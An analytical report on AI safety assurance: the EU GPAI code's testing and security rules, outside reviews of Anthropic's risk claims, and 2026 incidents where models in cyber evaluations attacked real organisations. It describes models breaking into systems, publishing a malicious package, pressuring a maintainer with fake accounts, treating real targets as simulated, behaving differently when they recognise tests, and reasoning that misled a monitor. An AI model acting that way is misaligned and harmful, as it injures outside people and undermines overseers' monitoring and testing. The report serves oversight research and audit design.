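| ALTAI | 28 | 0 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 75% | 61% |

On these counts, the three documents are nearly equal, so the published ranking no longer holds. The paper also gives two different figures for NIST's gap, 69.23% in the results and 56.41% in the discussion, and one of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

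Even a correct percentage would not support the claim in the paper's abstract that NIST's framework leaves 69% of identified risks "unaddressed". The researchers did not examine any organisation to see what it had addressed. The measure would also give a gap of 100% to a document with a single concern, rated high.

The paper also calculates a root cause score, which is the share of total risk that comes from each type of flaw, such as vague wording. Because the shares add up to 1, their average depends only on the number of types. The researchers found three types of flaw in ALTAI and four in each of the other two, which gives the published averages of 0.33 and 0.25. The paper nevertheless treats ALTAI's higher average as a sign of weakness.

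The individual concerns are more useful than the scores. NIST's text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the British toolkit suggests mapping where data flows but doesn't require it. The five researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, but the number of concerns is a poor measure of how much protection a document gives. A longer document has more sentences to object to, and Madhavan and colleagues accept that NIST's 78 concerns partly reflect its broader coverage. They illustrate the concerns with well-known failures, such as the data breach at the insurer Anthem, but don't show that the wording of any framework caused one. They also acknowledge that the British and EU documents were never meant to be security standards.

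### What the EU code asks for

The EU code uses "appropriate" and "state of the art" throughout, so a method that penalises vague wording would mark it down heavily. Yet the code addresses alignment-relevant risk far more directly than the other documents here.

The code gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must always assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes.

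For each risk, the developer tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead until it is. By the time it releases the model, it must normally have sent a report of its results and its reasons for proceeding to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The testing must include "open-ended testing" meant to find unexpected behaviours. This comes close to requiring depth in safety, whereas most of the schemes covered so far reward work that can be specified in advance.

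Open-ended testing is also hard to audit, since a developer could log an afternoon of aimless prompting as a test. The code guards against this by specifying the access and expertise testers need. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can show expertise through a doctorate or recognised publications, a respected evaluation method they designed, or three years of relevant work. The code doesn't mention professional certificates, including those that test knowledge of standards like these.

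The EU code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. One team evaluating a model for all four risks in turn would need at least 80. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, or about 130 business days, so the team could spend more than 60% of its time on these evaluations. But a large laboratory would use several teams, and the code lets developers reuse assessments that still apply.

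Much of that time would go into investigating the model, which a good safety team would want to do anyway. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured and unmeasured tasks may be complements here. Writing the reports is more likely to take time from research, and developers could show how much by publishing the hours they spend on each.

Developers must also bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally, with two exceptions. The first is for a model "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second is for a developer that looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The second exception is understandable while so few people can do the work, but it leaves the developer to judge who is qualified.

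### Security measured by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, describes five security levels for protecting model weights. It defines each level by the attacker a laboratory should be able to withstand, from amateurs up to the most capable states. The levels have no legal force of their own, but the EU code names the report as guidance that developers can compare their security against.

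The code also starts with attackers, requiring each developer to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which ones it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. States are not part of this minimum, but a developer must add any other attackers it expects.

Setting a goal this way avoids a weakness of the payment card standard, under which an assessor could confirm hundreds of controls without asking whether a particular gang could get through. But testing the goal properly is expensive, because somebody would have to hire ten skilled people for months. Showing an auditor a list of controls is much cheaper, and the code includes one. It calls for, among other things, a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, and a check at least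 every six months on who and what can access the weights. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

An ordinary security auditor could check most of this list today. The list also covers AI models as possible insider threats, and includes sandboxes (sealed environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company.

One exemption is too broad. It lets a developer skip all the security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for insider risk, because the weaker model can still act recklessly on the developer's own network.

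### A model that behaves well only in tests

The difference between the two documents is clearest for a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document name the risk? | No, the company's own risk assessment has to raise it | Yes, in its definition of deception |
| What must the company do? | Choose a control and follow it | Use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise deception during tests |
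| What is the main evidence? | Risk assessment, written procedure, test records, minutes of reviews | Results and methods, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, reasons for accepting the risk |
| Who examines it? | A certification body that the company hires | The AI Office |
| Could the company satisfy it while the model still deceives? | Yes, if the process is in order | Yes, if the best available methods missed the deception |

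Suppose a laboratory's risk assessment records that a model might recognise when it is being tested. The laboratory makes its head of evaluations responsible for the risk and schedules a check every quarter. An ISO auditor can confirm that the checks took place and that managers reviewed the results, but doesn't need to know whether the model would recognise the checks as tests. If the laboratory had never thought of the risk, an auditor with little knowledge of AI would probably not notice the omission.

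Under the EU code, the developer must also show that its tests have "external validity", meaning that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. This matters a great deal if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it misbehaves on 1% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and the developer runs 1,000 tests. If the model recognises none of them, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If it recognises 900, only the other 100 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none rises to $0.99^{100}$, or 37%.

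An assessor who counted all 1,000 tests as informative would conclude with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time, when the true rate is more than three times that.

The assessor therefore needs to know how many tests the model recognised and how it behaved in the others. Even this may not be enough if the model can hide its recognition. Anthropic already publishes readings of how often recognition affected the choices of Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema complained that the company gives little idea of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour. The AI Office could ask for an estimate of the size of that change.

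A developer could also meet the requirement with much less, because the code allows it to show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A competent writer could write this description without running another test. If the AI Office accepts such descriptions, the requirement will reward skill at passing audits. Developers will have to do research they might otherwise put off if the office insists on measurements.

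Published records can blur the same distinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the code's rules on drawing out a model's full abilities. One entry records that a developer relaxed limits on how much text a model could produce in hacking tests. This change is easy to document and helps a model that is trying its best, but it does little to expose one that is holding back on purpose.

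### When testing passes for a guarantee

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that no amount of testing of this kind can guarantee safety. They start from ordinary software, where each yes-or-no choice can double the number of routes through a program. A program with 50 independent choices has about $10^{15}$ routes, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 35 years. Engineers instead test a sample and predict the rest, which requires an assumption about errors they haven't seen.

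A language model accepts a far wider range of inputs, which makes the same problem worse. Training the model to behave doesn't remove it either, because human feedback is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and the model may draw the wrong general lesson from it. Developers attack their own models to find the remaining gaps, retrain the models on what they find, and repeat. Spelda and Stritecky point out that a deceptive model will break its rules later regardless of the test results. They argue that visible testing and retraining make safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, although these methods can't guarantee safety.

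Their argument against guarantees is sound, but they go too far in suggesting that EU law demands a guarantee. The code sets a standard of "acceptable" risk with a safety margin. It requires developers to explain their uncertainties and describe foreseeable conditions in which their reasoning would no longer hold, which is sensible given the limits of testing.

Incomplete testing is also more useful than their argument might suggest. A failure found in a test is real, however many cases remain untested, and the developer can act on it. But it is dangerous to treat a clean result as equally strong evidence. A customer who reads in a summary that a developer found the risk acceptable may never see the uncertainties behind that judgment.

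### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the code, each developer decides for itself which risks are acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office therefore enforces definitions it has little power over. According to Lena, developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling developers how to make them.

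The code already does some of this. Developers have to justify their criteria and keep a record of "key decisions", which the AI Office can request. The public gets only summaries, with commercially sensitive material removed. Martino Lena's complaint is therefore stronger for outsiders than for the regulator.

New York City's law on hiring software shows how badly a rule can work when companies judge for themselves whether it applies. The law requires employers who use certain automated tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results, but gives employers wide discretion over whether their software is covered. If an employer has published nothing, a job applicant can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it didn't apply.

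The EU code is better designed in this respect. The developer still makes the first judgment, but if it uses no outside evaluators, or claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, it must justify this in its report to the AI Office.

### What the AI Office can enforce

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are voluntary unless a contract or a law requires them. The EU code is also voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is not. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and says that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, but still has to comply with the Act.

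The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore still question a developer about a dangerous model even if the developer had done everything in the code, a freedom that cybersecurity assessors have seldom had.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act, according to the online guide *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

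The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative before then.

Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), which may be enough for a useful amount of testing. If four people needed 20 working days to evaluate one model for one risk, and each person worked 220 days a year, the unit could complete 99 evaluations a year, enough to cover all four risks for about 24 models. This assumes that nobody in the unit spends time reading developers' reports, and the US federal security law shows how much time official paperwork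 can take.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two other sources of information for the office, a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could be particularly useful against decoupling, because staff know whether their company follows the procedures it has described.

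Templates and checklists already exist for parts of the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write the policy the code requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for risk within a company.

A checklist suits that task, since a company either has an executive in charge of monitoring risk or it doesn't. A checklist for testing models for deception would be much riskier, because developers might stop at the listed methods and models trained on public text could learn to recognise them. The AI Office would do better to keep some of its own tests secret, run them on models that developers have already assessed and compare the results with the developers' reports.

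## The 2026 incidents in which AI models left their tests

The EU code relies on developers to test their models, but a test can itself cause harm. In 2026, several models that were supposed to attack practice targets broke into real organisations' systems instead.

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents by the next day. A fourth emerged in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found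 the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Four models on an open connection

An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models could in fact reach the open internet. They also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public models, as is normal when testing what a model can do.

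In the earliest case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by creating a network address conflict, which made the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to quit, but a configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic has studied this case least and is less worried by it, largely because the model tried to stop.

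Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its fictional target, then found a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When researchers paused a copy of the run and questioned the model, its answers identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time they also stated that it had permission.

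The researchers then replayed parts of the run, with and without small changes. The model acted against the company in about 69% of the unchanged replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's mistake was about permission, so an engineer who had only made the target look more real would not have corrected it.

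After 24 hours, a test environment shut down the machine that an unreleased research model was targeting. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and broke into a company's systems. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real. In July, Anthropic took this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when researchers later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of such runs would still be going after about 120 actions. Some runs might never stop if the chances were not independent.

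Letting the model quit had a much larger effect. In another set of replays, the instructions included a penalty-free command for ending a task that a fault had made impossible. The model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of these systems to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated and treated almost everything it found afterward as part of the simulation.

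To check how reasonable that was, researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so for only about 1% during the run. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. With stronger signs of a real internet, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the test stayed near 45%.

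Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet worked. When one line of output included it, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model also stopped more often when a reminder of its permitted targets was the last thing it had read (90% of the time) than when the reminder came three turns earlier (40%).

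### A British test with the internet switched on

In AISI's July case, the institute deliberately gave the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It wanted to let them download tools and to show what a capable human attacker could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in all against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

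In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The model had written that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real", yet it apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

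An error in some prompts made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. This explains only part of what happened, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Telling the model that its target was real

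Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether better information would have stopped the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying all the replies so that nothing reached the outside world.

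The edits did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. The edits did change its answers to direct questions. After about four, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

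This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped the same model. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, while AISI put its edits in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model worked. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that such information loses its effect within a few turns. But the two attacks also differed, so confirming this would require testing both placements on the same run.

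Mythos 5 also made bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should also have produced some errors that favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

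Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected an alignment test. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

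The replays were simulations, so a model that labelled them as such was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. That seems sensible, since Mythos 5 had also excused its actions as part of a simulation in July, while it was attacking a real person.

### Safeguards that already existed

In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models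 entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

Ordinary security practice covers much of what went wrong in the Anthropic and AISI cases. Several of the controls in NIST's catalogue apply to AI tests, although the catalogue was not written for them.

| Case | Safeguard | Already in a common framework? |
|---|---|---|
| All four Anthropic break-ins | Block outgoing connections and test the block | Yes, in NIST's catalogue |
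| All four Anthropic break-ins | Review logs promptly | Yes, in NIST's catalogue and the payment card standard |
| Opus 4.7 | A written list of permitted targets | Yes, for human testers, in NIST's guide to security testing |
| Opus 4.6 and the research model | A working way for the model to give up | No |
| AISI's July case | A fresh risk assessment as models improve | Yes, in general terms, in NIST's catalogue |
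| AISI's July case | Live monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope | Partly, as general system monitoring |
| Actions on real websites | Limits on which sites a model can reach and change | Yes, as least privilege |

How someone checks a control matters as much as whether it is on the list. An auditor who reviewed the paperwork for Anthropic's tests would have found a clear statement in the prompts that the models had no internet access, while an engineer who tried every route from the test machines to a public website would have found the fault.

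Timely review would also have made a large difference. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI discovered its own case within three days, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything either. The models had got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so controls like those in Cyber Essentials might have kept them out.

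But a company can review its logs and still miss the problem. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A company could have shown an auditor that this monitor ran every day and probably still have missed the worst of the four cases. METR has since raised wider doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

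The safeguard missing from the frameworks is a working way for the model to give up. It is easy to add to a checklist now, but it was much harder to think of beforehand, because someone first had to learn that a model with an impossible task and no way to quit may look for another target.

### What took longer to learn

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, McKerchar argued that long-standing security fundamentals still decide the outcome. He had drawn the same lesson from OpenAI's case, calling it more of a containment story than an attacker story. He is right about prevention, since proper isolation would have stopped all four of Anthropic's break-ins.

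Anthropic's first explanation of the models' behaviour was wrong. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it withdrew that account and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

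Anthropic had the first three transcripts all along, but researchers later questioned copies of the models, replayed the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. To design those experiments, they had to know that written reasoning can leave out what drove an action, and that a small change in a question can change the answer. They also had to know how little they could prove with some of their tools. Readings of Mythos 5's internal activity suggested unspoken doubts about the simulation, but Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

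No existing checklist would have shown that Mythos 5 discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic's alignment tests before release did not reveal it either. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

An earlier training decision probably made the problem worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff suspected these exercises made the model lazy, and found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

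Both organisations already had some of the relevant knowledge. On 21 July, a week before its alarm went off, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in reports on earlier models. Neither organisation tightened its tests in time. One possible reason is that the people who studied the models' behaviour were not the people who decided what the test machines could reach, but the published accounts don't show whether this was the case.

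The missing checks look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. No source shows that compliance work caused any of the lapses. Anthropic already held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and AISI blames an outdated judgement about risk. Neither has published how many hours its staff spent on audits, so there is no way to tell whether audits took time away from checking the tests.

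## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk claims

Anthropic corrected its own first explanation of the 2026 incidents. Customers and governments can't rely on a company to do that every time, so outsiders have begun to review what AI companies say about the dangers of their models. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims, including that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A year later, METR examined a broader claim about stronger models.

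### Anthropic's argument and METR's answer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low.

1. The models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which would help a model do harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed.
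4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

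Anthropic supports the third claim with four weaker ones, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question and an assessment of their alignment. Each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are meant to make it "very unlikely". Whether they do depends on how independent they are. If a reader starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment (odds of 1 to 4) and three further pieces of evidence each halve the odds, the chance falls to about 3% (odds of 1 to 32). But if all three share a weakness, such as reliance on tests that the model recognises, they may be worth little more than one piece, and the chance is still about 11%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

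METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

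This agreement may not last. The argument that models are too limited to be dangerous weakens as they become more capable, so risk claims have to depend more on alignment tests and monitoring, and METR had doubts about both.

### What a compliance auditor would have checked

A compliance auditor could have compared the same report with Anthropic's own policy. The auditor would have checked whether the company published on time, covered every model it had promised to cover, described its monitoring, listed its limitations and carried out its internal review. The report has sections on all these subjects, so Anthropic might well have passed. But a customer could not have learned from the audit whether the eight claims were true or whether the conclusion followed from them.

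In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case, in its February report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and said it had found in its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the danger that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

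An auditor who recounted the survey forms would probably have caught the missing answer. The other objections required someone who knew how these surveys go wrong and could think of a danger the company had not included.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A pass-or-fail certificate cannot record that a company reached the right conclusion for inadequate reasons. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. Readers could therefore see what was wrong with the original report even if Anthropic later fixed it.

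### More access, more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to do their review earlier, did not benefit from this arrangement.

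The new access led to a more ambitious study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

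It is sensible to keep secret a detailed account of how one laboratory sped up its research, since all the others could use it. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't see the evidence where they most need to. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

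Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should see enough of the evidence to form their own opinion on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence would let other companies copy methods that work and make it easier to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, but accepts that commercial secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

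METR's deeper access led it to disagree with Anthropic on a substantive point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It gave its expectations of future models as the main reason, so the review may not have influenced the decision.

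### Evaluators who can be sent home

All of this work depends on Anthropic's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also depended on the companies agreeing to take part. METR can't compel any developer to open its records.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, far fewer than Anthropic, and shares a research centre with some staff of AI laboratories. It discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from the laboratories but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges points out is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have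 invested in Anthropic, but acknowledges having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

Gyges overstates the case by treating these ties as enough to make METR's work worthless. The article appeared before the October and November reviews, in which METR called one section of Anthropic's report far from adequate and publicly doubted the company's judgment in another. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do that. Still, readers can't know which questions METR might have pursued if it had no reason to protect its access. Gyges's objection about authority is also hard to answer, because METR's staff know that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

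Anthropic accepts that evaluators should be independent. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and that they need enough expertise to understand how tests can mislead. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. More evaluators would make Anthropic less dependent on METR, though it would still choose all of them.

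Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company should host evaluators in this way, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison leaves out the most important difference, that a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Some American legislators want to give evaluators the same protection. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026, it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. Two other bills would also create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but neither had become law.

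Government evaluators would have secure access, but the government would have to find people who could do the work. AISI shows that a government can find such people, but hiring enough of them to cover several American laboratories at once would be harder, since the laboratories want the same people.

### A plan for a profession of AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for turning such reviews into a regular system. Private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would check leading AI developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside it even if it is never released.

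Audits differ in how much they prove, so the plan grades them by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all leading AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
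| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Access should increase with the level and may include the model's internals, training methods, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. A few members of the team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was modest by this scale because it rested on a single company document. METR's November work seems closer to AAL-2.

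The levels would help customers, who may now see "independently assessed" without knowing whether the assessor spent an afternoon reading a report or six months inside the company. But a grade for an audit's depth doesn't show how good the auditor was. A careless firm could have all the access AAL-2 requires and still miss the main problem.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would certify auditors in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. A firm endorsed for information security might work with one endorsed for testing alignment on an audit that needed both. The proposal would also let auditors choose their own methods and measures, whereas many now have to confirm what the company selected. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer applied. A new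 model or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, which would avoid the payment card industry's problem of certificates that are out of date within weeks.

A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the accountants who audit listed companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

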